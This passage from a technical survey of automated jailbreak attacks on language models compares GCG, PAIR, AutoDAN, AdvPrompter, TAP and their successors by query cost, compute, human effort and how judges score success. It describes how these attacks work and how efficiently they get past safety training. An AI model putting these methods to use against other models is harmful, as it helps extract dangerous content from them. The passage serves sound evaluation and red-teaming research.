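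GASP's lead is much smaller on standard test sets, even with GASPEval as the judge. On AdvBench, GASP scored 63% on Llama-2 and AdvPrompter 51%. On HarmBench, AdvPrompter was slightly ahead, 39% to 38% on Llama-2 and 76% to 72% on Mistral. AdvPrompter's drop from 51% on AdvBench to 7% on Basani and Zhang's own requests suggests that a trained suffix writer can fail on unfamiliar requests, though its 39% on HarmBench shows that it doesn't always do so.

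Basani and Zhang also report success rates of 47% on GPT-4o and 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AdvPrompter could have attacked either model only through transfer. In a survey of 52 people, most of them university students, 79% chose GASP's prompts as the easiest to read among those from four methods, and 16% chose AdvPrompter's.

### What other successors change

Di and colleagues designed ProAdvPrompter to keep AdvPrompter's suffixes from changing the subject. It places the request in a template that spells out the desired response, and trains the attacker model in two stages. The first is much like AdvPrompter's training. In the second, the attacker model writes complete suffixes, the program tests them, and the model trains only on the successful ones, with a preference for requests on which few suffixes have succeeded. With ten attempts, ProAdvPrompter succeeded on 99.68% of AdvBench requests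 to Llama-2 and 97.12% to Llama-3-8B, about twice the rate of earlier trained suffix writers.

The template came from another research group's attack, and by itself it jailbroke Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Mistral nearly every time, so the trained suffix could add almost nothing on those three models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 test the training better, but even there ProAdvPrompter started from a strong human-written template, much as the genetic AutoDAN started from its DAN prompt, while AdvPrompter had no such starting point.

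Das, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, changed AdvPrompter to use nucleus sampling, which picks at random from only the most probable tokens, to get more varied text. They put the resulting text into prompts built around film plots and reported higher success on GPT-3.5 and Gemma-7B.

Other researchers question whether the attacker model needs this training. In *LIAR*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) sampled many prompts from a model without attack training and kept the best one. They report success rates as high as those of the leading attacks, with a tenth of the perplexity. This fits Paulus and colleagues' finding that even a Llama-2 without attack training does better with more attempts.

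Training matters more when the attacker has only one attempt. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes an attacker model fine-tuned to rewrite the whole request as a narrative. Its prompts worked against GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, on 81.0% of 200 held-out AdvBench requests, while Llama-3-8B without this fine-tuning, asked to reframe the same requests, succeeded on 12.0%. The fine-tuned model's prompts also worked on 79.5% of requests to Llama 3, 66.5% to GPT-4 and 33.0% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

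Some models trained to write suffixes give up readability. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) presents a generator whose suffixes have higher perplexity than AdvPrompter's. The generator in *SALSA* (2026) is trained on GCG suffixes that worked on several families of models, and can produce hundreds of new ones within seconds. These methods make it possible to repeat GCG's kind of attack with little computation, but the more closely their suffixes resemble GCG's, the more easily a perplexity filter can detect them.

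## What each method costs in queries, computing time and human work

GCG is the usual baseline for comparing running times, but its reported time varies widely between papers. Chao and colleagues report 1.8 hours per request and Paulus and colleagues 20.6 minutes. Liu and colleagues report 922 seconds, or about 15 minutes. They allowed GCG up to 1,000 rounds instead of the usual 500, but stopped it as soon as an attack seemed to work. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured 3.4 seconds per round on Llama-2-7B and 7.5 on Vicuna-13B, or about 28 and 63 minutes for 500 rounds.

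At least three of the four groups used A100 graphics processors, so most of this sevenfold spread must come from the target model, the stopping rule and the code. A time from one paper is therefore a poor guide to a time from another, and comparisons within a paper are safer.

### The figures side by side

In the table below, the brackets give GCG's time in the same paper. Times in different rows are not comparable.

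| Method | Access to the target | Target queries per request | Time per prompt | Hardware | One-off training | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | About 256,000 | 15 minutes to 1.8 hours | A100 | None | Affirmative openings |
| PAIR | Black-box | At most 90 | 34 seconds (GCG: 1.8 hours) | Ordinary computer and hosted models | None | Three instruction templates with sample prompts |
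| Genetic AutoDAN | Grey-box | Every prompt in the population, for up to 100 rounds | 715 seconds (GCG: 922 seconds) | One A100, plus GPT-4 | None | A DAN prompt, openings and a list of refusal phrases |
| Gradient AutoDAN | White-box | About 2,000 per token, up to 256,000 | 22.9 minutes (GCG: 20.6 minutes) | A100 | None | Affirmative openings |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Black-box | Averages of 10 to 125 in tests | – | Attacker, scorer and summariser models | Up to 7,500 warm-up attempts, then five passes through the requests | Instructions for the three models |
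| AdvPrompter | Grey-box in training, none afterwards | One per attempt after training | 1 to 2 seconds (GCG: 20.6 minutes) | Two A100s for training | 16 to 20 hours | Affirmative openings for 312 requests |

The queries in this table differ in who can see them. GCG sends its queries to a model on the attacker's own machine, where nobody else sees them, while PAIR may send its queries to a commercial provider.

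A PAIR query takes much longer than a GCG query, because it involves three models and a reply of up to 150 tokens, while GCG only computes the probability of a fixed opening to the reply. On Vicuna, GCG used about 25,000 times as many queries as a successful PAIR attack but only about 190 times as much time. PAIR also needs only 366 megabytes of memory on a CPU, while GCG needs 72 gigabytes on a GPU.

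### PAIR's cost when failures count

Chao and colleagues report "queries per success", the average number of queries in the attacks that worked. A lower number doesn't mean that a model is easier to break. PAIR averaged 13.7 queries per success on Claude 1 and 23.7 on GPT-4, but it broke Claude 1 on only 3% of requests and GPT-4 on 48%. The Claude 1 average leaves out the 97 requests on which PAIR used all its queries without success.

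An attacker pays for those too. PAIR stops only when it succeeds or runs out of attempts, so a failure should use the whole query budget. If $p$ is the success rate, $q$ the reported queries per success and $B$ the budget, the expected cost of one success is

$$q + \frac{1-p}{p}\,B.$$

GPT-4 has 0.52/0.48, or 1.08, failed attempts for every successful one. A successful attempt uses 23.7 queries on average and a failed one uses 90, so each success takes 23.7 + 1.08 × 90, or about 121 queries, including the failures.

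| Target | Success rate | Reported queries per success | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | No success in 9,000 queries |

The figures for the cautious models are very rough. Four successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%, which would mean roughly 900 to 8,000 queries per success on Llama-2. The figures also depend on when the attacker gives up. Most of PAIR's successes come early, so an attacker who has many requests and doesn't need any particular one to succeed could stop sooner on each and use fewer queries per success.

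The same correction applies to GCG. In this experiment it jailbroke Vicuna on 56% of requests and Llama-2 on 2%, so it used about 457,000 queries per success on Vicuna and 12.8 million on Llama-2. PAIR still used thousands of times fewer queries per success on both models.

Chao and colleagues report that PAIR costs an average of $0.026 on Vicuna, an easy target. It isn't clear whether this average includes failed attacks. A success costs about 3 cents if it does and about 6 cents if it doesn't. At the price per query implied by the 6-cent figure, a success on Llama-2 would cost about $6. Almost anyone could afford that, but the total would matter to someone testing hundreds of requests.

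Counting the queries used on failed requests can also change which attack looks more efficient. In Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment, TAP used about twice as many queries per request as PAIR on Claude 3 Opus but succeeded more often, so it needed about 194 queries per success and PAIR about 229. The gap was much wider on GPT-4 Turbo, where TAP needed 27 queries per success and PAIR 107.

Running PAIR as its description suggests, with thirty conversations at once, sends at least thirty queries before the judge has scored anything. The reported average of 10 queries on Vicuna is therefore possible only if the conversations run one after another or the count stops at the first success. An attacker who runs the conversations in parallel to save time would send more queries than the paper reports.

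### When AdvPrompter's training pays for itself

AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one or two seconds, but only after training that took an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes for a 7B target and 20 hours and 4 minutes for a 13B one. The gradient AutoDAN needs no training and took 22.9 minutes for each individually optimised suffix. Training for a 7B target lasted 972 minutes, so the two methods break even after

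$$\frac{972}{22.9} \approx 42 \text{ prompts}.$$

That break-even point is measured in wall-clock time. Training used two A100s, so if the baseline ran on one, as it did in Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' timings, the break-even point in GPU time is about 85 prompts. For a 13B target, the break-even points are 53 prompts in wall-clock time and 105 in GPU time.

Counting evaluations of the target model gives a third estimate. During training, AdvPrompter searches for a suffix for each of 312 requests in each of ten passes. Each search tries 48 candidates for the first token and 192 for each of the other 29, or 5,616 in all, so training takes about 17.5 million evaluations. The gradient-based AutoDAN runs for up to 500 steps of 512 candidates, or 256,000 evaluations, so training AdvPrompter takes as many evaluations as about 68 full-length AutoDAN searches.

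By all three estimates, training AdvPrompter is worthwhile for a large set of harmful requests but not for a single one. Running the gradient AutoDAN separately on all 520 AdvBench requests would take more than eight days, and training AdvPrompter instead would save most of that time.

Counting successes instead of prompts hardly changes the break-even point, which is about 40 successes. On Vicuna-7B, 92.7% of individual searches with the gradient AutoDAN worked, or about one success every 25 minutes. AdvPrompter needed ten attempts per request to reach 87.5% on new requests, but it writes ten attempts in about 15 seconds.

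On Llama-2 the break-even point seems to come much sooner, after about nine successes, because the individual searches usually fail. But without its warm start, AdvPrompter succeeded on only eight of the 104 test requests (7.7%), one short of nine. With the warm start, it would reach nine after about 20 requests, though the warm start needs extra searches and training that the 16 hours apparently leave out.

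The break-even calculation also assumes that the alternative to AdvPrompter is a new search for every request. An attacker could instead search once for a universal suffix, which took an average of 5.6 hours with GCG and 6.0 with the gradient AutoDAN, and reuse it without further searching. AdvPrompter takes longer than a single universal suffix however many requests the attacker makes, so training it is worthwhile only if it has a higher success rate. The comparison changes if the attacker wants a variety of suffixes. Ten universal suffixes from the gradient AutoDAN would take 60 hours, and AdvPrompter takes less time once the attacker needs three or more.

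### Forty-fold, eleven-fold, 800-fold

Paulus and colleagues say that their search evaluates 48 candidates per token where the gradient AutoDAN evaluates 2,048, a 40-fold reduction. The AutoDAN figure is right, because that method evaluates 512 candidates in each of about four rounds per token. But the figure of 48 covers only one beam. The published algorithm samples 48 candidates for each of four partial suffixes, so it evaluates 192 for every token after the first, and the reduction is about 11-fold.

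AdvPrompter also saves evaluations by writing shorter suffixes. It stops at 30 tokens, while 500 steps of the gradient-based AutoDAN produce about 125. Over a whole suffix, AdvPrompter's search therefore makes about 46 times fewer evaluations, which is close to the published figure, though the reason for the reduction is different.

The AdvPrompter paper's most prominent speed claim is that its method is 800 times as fast as the gradient AutoDAN. This is about right for the trained model, which takes one or two seconds where the gradient AutoDAN takes 22.9 minutes. But the paper also applies the figure to the search that AdvPrompter uses during training, where it looks far too high. Training for a 7B target involves 3,120 searches in 16 hours and 12 minutes on two GPUs, or one every 19 seconds including fine-tuning. That is roughly 70 times as fast as the gradient AutoDAN.

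### What the figures leave out

Each PAIR query to the target also requires a call to the attacker and another to the judge, so 121 queries per success on GPT-4 means more than 360 calls to language models. On each call, the attacker also processes its long instructions and the conversation so far. Genetic AutoDAN's reported time of 715 seconds comes without a price for its calls to GPT-4.

The choice of attacker model affects the number of queries PAIR needs more than the reported averages suggest. Against Vicuna, PAIR needed 22 queries per success with Mixtral as the attacker, 45 with Vicuna and 69 with GPT-3.5, including queries spent on failed attempts.

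In *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count failed attempts and report that PAIR and another iterative attack often use tens of thousands or even millions of tokens per success. The 2.81 calls per success they report for their own attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one divided by its success rate of 35.57%. This figure leaves out the preparation calls that built and tested the attack's templates, some of which went through several rounds of revision.

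A time per prompt also leaves out the runs used for tuning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried three weights on Llama-2 before one gave a reasonable success rate, and Paulus and colleagues used a different weight for Llama-2 than for their other targets. The gradient-based AutoDAN and GCG produce many intermediate suffixes in each run, and picking the best one requires collecting and judging more replies from the target.

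AdvPrompter learns to attack a particular model. When Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned two targets to refuse its prompts, it almost stopped working on them, and even after retraining it succeeded less often than before. A provider that updates its model every few months could force an attacker to retrain AdvPrompter repeatedly, unless the old suffixes still work on the new version. PAIR needs no training, but it would have to search again for any prompt that had stopped working.

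The figures for queries and computing time don't include the hours people spend writing templates, but experiments that remove the human contribution show how much computing it replaces. Removing PAIR's hand-written sample prompts raised its reported queries per success on Vicuna only from 13 to 14, but that figure leaves out failed attempts. With those included, queries per success rose from 20 to 42.

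Genetic AutoDAN gives a comparable estimate in GPU time. Dividing Liu and colleagues' time per request by the success rate on Llama-2 gives the time per success:

| Version | Time per request | Time per success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 922 seconds | 34 minutes |
| Genetic search from a plain instruction | 838 seconds | 51 minutes |
| Adding the DAN prototype | 767 seconds | 31 minutes |
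| Adding rewriting by GPT-4 | 723 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Adding the search over words | 715 seconds | 20 minutes |

Starting AutoDAN's genetic search from the DAN prompt saved about 20 minutes of A100 time per success, and without that prompt the search was slower than GCG. Liu and colleagues didn't have to write the prompt themselves, but a harder target may require a new one. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that Llama-2 and Claude may need more manual work, including changes to PAIR's templates.

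### Readable attacks at equal compute and equal fluency

Most of the comparisons so far give one attack more computing time, more attempts or more freedom to write gibberish. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues matched the attacks more closely, giving GCG, the gradient AutoDAN and a version of GCG with a fluency term the same 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. Computing time still differed, because the gradient AutoDAN's steps get slower as its suffix grows and take twice as long as GCG's at 100 to 150 tokens. But the gradient AutoDAN usually reached its best result on Vicuna-7B within about 200 steps.

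When all three methods ran for the same number of steps and their prompts did not have to be fluent, each jailbroke Vicuna, Guanaco and Pythia every time on the request used for the search, so readability gave no advantage there. When the methods learned from 25 requests and were tested on new ones, GCG had a small lead.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues then imposed a common fluency limit. They rejected any suffix with a perplexity above 884, a threshold that would also reject 10% of ordinary user prompts. These are the success rates on new requests after learning from 25:

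| Target | GCG with fluency term, no limit | GCG, with limit | GCG with fluency term, with limit | Gradient AutoDAN, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86.9% | 0% | 21.1% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 87.2% | 0% | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 94.0% | 0% | 78.7% | 95.5% |

The readable attack now has the higher success rate on every model, by 67 points on Vicuna and by about 20 on the two easier models. A stricter perplexity limit would probably widen the gap, since the fluency term lowered GCG's average perplexity only to between 287 and 1,143, still far above the gradient AutoDAN's. On Llama-2, the fluency term cut GCG's success rate on the training request from 33.3% to zero and still left its perplexity at nearly 17,000.

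The modified GCG in this test was a weak competitor, however, because it shortlisted candidates without considering fluency. The test shows only that one simple repair to GCG fails, and a better one might work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* adapts several well-known attacks to a common fluency limit, based on how often short sequences of words occur in ordinary text. Under that limit the ranking reverses, and attacks that search token by token do considerably better than attacks written by language models. Whether readable attacks lead when fluency is held equal therefore depends on how well researchers adapt the unreadable ones to the limit.

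There is some evidence of how genetic AutoDAN compares with GCG on equal compute. On the same A100, AutoDAN took 22% less time per request and still succeeded more often on Llama-2, but with help from the DAN prompt and GPT-4. Without them, it took 9% less time than GCG and succeeded much less often.

Whether PAIR or GCG performs better depends on the experiment. In Chao and colleagues' 2023 experiment, GCG was far ahead on Llama-2. On JailbreakBench, both methods almost always failed on Llama-2, and PAIR led by 32 points on Vicuna with a tiny fraction of GCG's computation. An attacker with a graphics processor and the target's weights might reasonably have chosen either method.

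## How success is counted and how far that moves the numbers

Success rates differ between these experiments partly because the judges differ. For several attacks, changing only the judge moves the success rate by 80 percentage points or more. The number of replies also matters, because an attack usually counts as successful if the judge accepts just one.

### Phrase lists, classifiers and rubrics

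The simplest judge checks whether a reply contains any phrase from a list of refusals, and the experiments on AdvPrompter and the two 2023 AutoDAN attacks relied on this method. Chao and colleagues print a list from GCG's inventors that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot assist", but also "legally", "creativity" and "self-care", so a harmful reply that mentions creativity counts as a refusal. Paulus and colleagues found a similar error in their own results, where the target apologised that it couldn't develop mobile apps, then explained how to build one that collects personal data without consent. The method can also inflate the success rate, because it counts a harmless reply, such as a recipe for a bomb pop cake, as a success if it contains no refusal phrase.

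A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on examples that people have labelled or compared. Llama Guard, the judge in PAIR's revised experiment, checks a reply against a list of unsafe content. Under its instructions, a reply that only agrees to the request and restates it is safe, but a phrase list would count the same reply as a success.

The third option is to give a general language model a written scoring guide, or rubric. The best known is StrongREJECT, which asks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the ratings for specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, the score is

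$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or about 0.63. Disclaimers usually don't lower the score, and a reply with no specific help counts as a refusal.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), who introduced this rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier automated judges rated jailbreaks as much more effective than people did. This was partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable, so the model complied but gave poor answers.

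A judge's results depend on its rubric as well as the model that applies it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges with human labels and finds large differences between judges that run on the same language model. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller criteria and scores each one, did best. StrongREJECT did consistently well, and HarmBench's trained classifier was competitive.

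On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's result drops from 87.5% to 72.8% under StrongREJECT, but the two figures measure different things. The 87.5% is a share of requests, while the 72.8% is based on the highest score among the ten replies to each request, and a reply written as a story or a joke scores about 0.5. The 15-point drop could mean that 15% of the requests got only useless replies, or that 30% got half-useful ones.

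### Six judges against three people

Before choosing a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. They then compared six judges with the experts' majority vote.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmless replies called jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
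| Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false alarms worse than misses and because anyone can download it and repeat the experiment. They say it had the lowest false-alarm rate, although GPT-4 Turbo tied with it at 7% and the BERT classifier did better at 4%. In a sample this small, that difference is about two replies.

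When the judge misses a jailbreak, PAIR tries again, but a false alarm ends the search and counts as a success. If PAIR had only one attempt per request, a judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks would limit its measured success rate to about 53%, even if every attempt worked. PAIR scored 88% on Vicuna with this judge because it could try again after a miss. Extra attempts make up for misses but also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

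A false-alarm rate also depends on the replies being classified. PAIR sent Claude 2 about 9,000 prompts and recorded no successes. At a 7% false-alarm rate, Llama Guard would have raised around 630 false alarms. Claude 2 probably gave mostly plain refusals, which are easy to classify, while the labelled sample must have contained harder cases.

### Eight attacks, three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a test of eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, a newer open model. They used the same 50 AdvBench requests as PAIR's 2023 experiment. They judged the results by checking for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

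The tests covered PAIR, GCG, the genetic AutoDAN and five simpler attacks. One of the simpler attacks translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. DeepInception places the request inside nested science fiction stories, and the in-context attack puts twenty examples of harmful answers before the request. The persuasion attack has a language model rephrase the request using five persuasion techniques, and the rewriting attack has the target model rephrase it.

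Each cell below gives the success rate in percent by refusal phrases, then by the classifier, then by the rubric.

| Attack | Most replies per request | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 92 / 50 / 2 | 100 / 80 / 6 | 96 / 58 / 0 |
| DeepInception | 1 | 48 / 0 / 30 | 78 / 0 / 32 | 72 / 0 / 50 |
| In-context examples | 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 4 / 44 | 2 / 0 / 2 |
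| Persuasion | 5 | 26 / 0 / 22 | 92 / 18 / 100 | 68 / 2 / 36 |
| PAIR | 9 | 88 / 60 / 8 | 96 / 44 / 34 | 90 / 34 / 20 |
| GCG | 1 | 34 / 4 / 18 | 90 / 36 / 34 | 74 / 24 / 28 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 1 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 4 / 64 | 86 / 16 / 46 |
| Rewriting | 25 | 66 / 4 / 0 | 98 / 34 / 64 | 100 / 8 / 4 |
| No attack | 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 30 / 4 / 24 | 8 / 0 / 0 |

PAIR's success rate on Llama-2 is 88% when any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, and 8% when replies are graded by the rubric. The 8% is close to the 4% and 10% that Chao and colleagues reported. The 88% is probably so much higher because PAIR's attacker often drifts off-topic, as the TAP paper found, and an answer to an off-topic prompt contains no refusal.

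Whether PAIR's readable prompts beat GCG's unreadable ones also depends on the judge. PAIR leads on all three models when success is judged by refusal phrases. Under the rubric, GCG leads on Llama-2 and Qwen3 and ties with PAIR on Vicuna, even though PAIR had up to nine replies per request and GCG had one.

Translation had the highest success rate when replies were judged by refusal phrases and the lowest when they were judged by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that had gone to the classifier and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier had accepted 40 of the 50, so it must have accepted at least 21 of those translations. It appears to be the BERT classifier from Chao and colleagues' comparison, where it wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless replies but missed most real jailbreaks. Those misses may explain why it gave DeepInception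 a score of zero on every model.

The rubric does not always produce the lowest success rate. For the persuasion attack on Vicuna, it gave 100%, compared with 92% under the refusal-phrase check. Ignoring disclaimers could explain some of the difference, but Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts that it later judged.

The genetic AutoDAN's 4% on Llama-2 needs a different explanation, because the AutoDAN paper also used refusal phrases to count successes and reported 61%. The original test ran Llama-2 without a system prompt, so any system prompt in the new test could have hurt the attack. The original search also stopped as soon as a reply contained no refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues generated one final reply with some randomness, so a prompt that had worked once might fail the next time. They also used 50 requests instead of 520 and carried over a smaller share of the best prompts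 in each round. A general fault in the new set-up is less likely, since GCG still reached 34% with a quarter of the steps that had given it 45% in the AutoDAN paper. Nguyen and colleagues weren't trying to reproduce the original scores, and their experiment can't separate these explanations.

The study is better evidence about judges than about the attacks. It covers three small models, and it gave PAIR nine prompts instead of 90 and GCG half its usual steps. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once and never checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels. They acknowledge that they still need to verify the code that rescales the scores and selects replies. The three judges may not all have seen the same replies. The refusal-phrase check counted a success if any reply lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier scored only one reply, picked by a separate model.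 The 80-point gap for PAIR is too large to be noise, but the exact value of 8% is uncertain because it represents only four requests.

### What repeated tries do to a success rate

By the formula for independent tries, $1-(1-p)^n$, a 1% chance per try becomes much larger over PAIR's budget of 90:

$$1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 0.60.$$

A method that almost never works would therefore have a success rate of 60%. With 400 tries it would have 98%.

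Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition without any attack. They sent Llama-2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one reply per request, the success rate had been zero by every judge. With 100 replies, it was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the rubric and about 42% by an informal hand check. Some of the accepted replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request, but the hand check suggests that many were real successes, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

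The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose no reply is ever harmful, but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of them, independently of one another. It will then record a success on 39.5% of requests with 50 replies per request, and on 60% with 90. A perfect judge would record the same rates if each reply had a real 1% chance of being a jailbreak, so the two cases can't be told apart by success rate alone. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a large set also inflates the success rate, because it favours replies that the judge overrates. A judge that is accurate on single replies may therefore be unreliable when it has to find the best of many.

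Adaptive attacks don't necessarily follow the formula. PAIR's chance of success can rise from round to round if the feedback helps, or fall if the attacker gets stuck. PAIR also stops when the judge accepts a reply, so the judge affects which prompts PAIR writes.

The formula also fails when requests differ, even for plain repetition. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 90 tries now succeed on only 42% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case when they sampled 49 replies from Llama-2 for each of 100 requests under many settings. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it gave a small chance of success on others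 where success had been almost impossible, and a small chance per reply can produce at least one success in 49 tries.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one wouldn't show which drug is better. They argue that two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and if both are accurate measurements of those quantities (measurement validity).

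To check a success rate for coherence, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which requests the test represents, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts it gets. The chance that at least one of 90 prompts works is different from the chance that a particular prompt works. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each got. At first, rewriting succeeded 64% of the time under the rubric and DeepInception 32%. They then gave DeepInception five replies instead of one and cut rewriting from five searches to one, with at most five replies. With these limits, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. Rewriting lost starting points as well as replies, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

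Validity can fail even if both tests use the same judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate for single replies, the judge will on average report

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that it recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. On one model's replies the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, and on the other's it has 90% and 30%. It is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other.

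The choice of judge can change which model appears easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that had a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

A test can also include requests that a model could answer without breaking any rules. One large comparison of jailbreaks used ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering the other two clearly wouldn't.

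PAIR's comparison with ten hand-written templates isn't like for like, because it sets the best of up to 90 prompts against the templates' average. Chao and colleagues themselves say that it is not necessarily fair. But the average does limit how many requests at least one template could have worked on. On GPT-4 the average was 3% over 100 requests, or about 30 successes in 1,000 attempts. At least one template therefore worked on between about 3 requests, if all ten templates succeeded on the same ones, and about 30, if each success was on a different request.

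| Target | PAIR, up to 90 prompts | Templates, average | Templates, at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 56% | 56% to 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% | 17% to 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% | 20% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% | 3% to 30% |

On GPT-4, PAIR beats the best possible result for the templates, so averaging alone doesn't explain its lead there. On the other three models, we can't tell from the published figures which did better. PAIR also had nine times as many attempts, which gave Llama Guard more chances to wrongly flag a reply. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of prompts and have people check the replies counted as successes.

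### What one confirmed jailbreak proves

How success is counted arguably matters little to someone looking for weaknesses. If a person reads a reply and confirms that it gives real help with something the model should refuse, the model has a weakness, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. Their argument is about comparing success rates, and they regard red teaming as useful for producing such "existence proof" examples.

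The objection is sound, and it is enough for a developer who needs to know whether there is anything to fix. But the judge's verdict might be a false alarm after 90 attempts, so the proof has to come from a confirmed reply. One confirmed jailbreak also can't replace a success rate for judging whether a repair made attacks rarer, whether PAIR is better than GCG, or how many queries an attacker should expect to need.

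### What a success rate has to come with

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both give recommendations for reporting. Taken together, they would require a usable report of ASR to state:

- what counts as success, with any score threshold, and whether the percentage refers to requests or to single replies;
- which requests the test used, and why answering them would be harmful;
- the exact version of the target, its system prompt and its sampling settings;
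- what access the attacker had, how many replies and separate searches it got per request, when it stopped, and how many calls it made to other models;
- how often the unchanged requests succeed with the same settings and the same number of replies;
- the judge's version and instructions, which replies it saw, and whether it also guided the attack;
- the judge's error rates against human labels, separately for each target and attack;
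- how much the result varies when the whole experiment is repeated.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting the success rate at several budgets, so that readers can see how much of it comes from extra attempts.

The reporting of PAIR's 48% success rate on GPT-4 meets much of this standard. Chao and colleagues give the model version, the temperature, the limit of 30 searches with three rounds each, the stopping rule and the judge's overall error rates. They don't report how often GPT-4 would have answered the unchanged requests, how the judge's errors differed between models, or how much the 48% would change in a second run.

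## The published attacks re-run on newer models

Few papers report everything on that list, so the surest way to compare attacks is to re-run them on a shared test bench, with the same requests, target models, settings and judge. Without one, results for the same attack on the same model can differ widely. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that TAP broke GPT-4o on 94% of requests, while *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 86% and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reported 36%. The two higher figures come from AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. Luo and Han used JailbreakBench requests, HarmBench's classifier as the judge, and a different model to score replies during the search.

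Attacks often did worse on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the main benchmarks of 2024, than in their inventors' own tests. For example, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was 84% in its inventors' tests but 35.8% with HarmBench's requests and classifier. These early tests used models from 2023 and 2024.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

Each new attack has to be adapted to a test bench, and when this is done by hand, it often happens weeks or months after publication. Fang and colleagues automated the job. One language model reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. Their system rebuilt 30 attacks, taking 28 minutes each on average. It had the original code to consult for 22 of them and only the paper for the other eight.

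Each rebuilt attack first had to reproduce a published result on the same target, with the same judge where possible. PAIR scored 64% on GPT-4, compared with the 62% Chao and colleagues had reported. TAP scored 86% on GPT-4o, compared with a published 94%. If the rebuilt versions faced 50 requests, as the originals did, PAIR had one more success and TAP had four fewer. Across all 30 attacks, the new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average difference is small partly because positive and negative differences cancel. The typical difference was 5.7 points in either direction, and the largest were 16 points below the published rate and 20 points above it.

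A one-sided correction also raised the average. When an attack fell more than ten points short of its published result, a second coding agent looked for the fault and repaired it, but no agent did the same for results that came out too high. Repairs to six attacks cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6, which raised the average over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, the rebuilt attacks would have averaged about 1.5 points below the published figures, which is still close.

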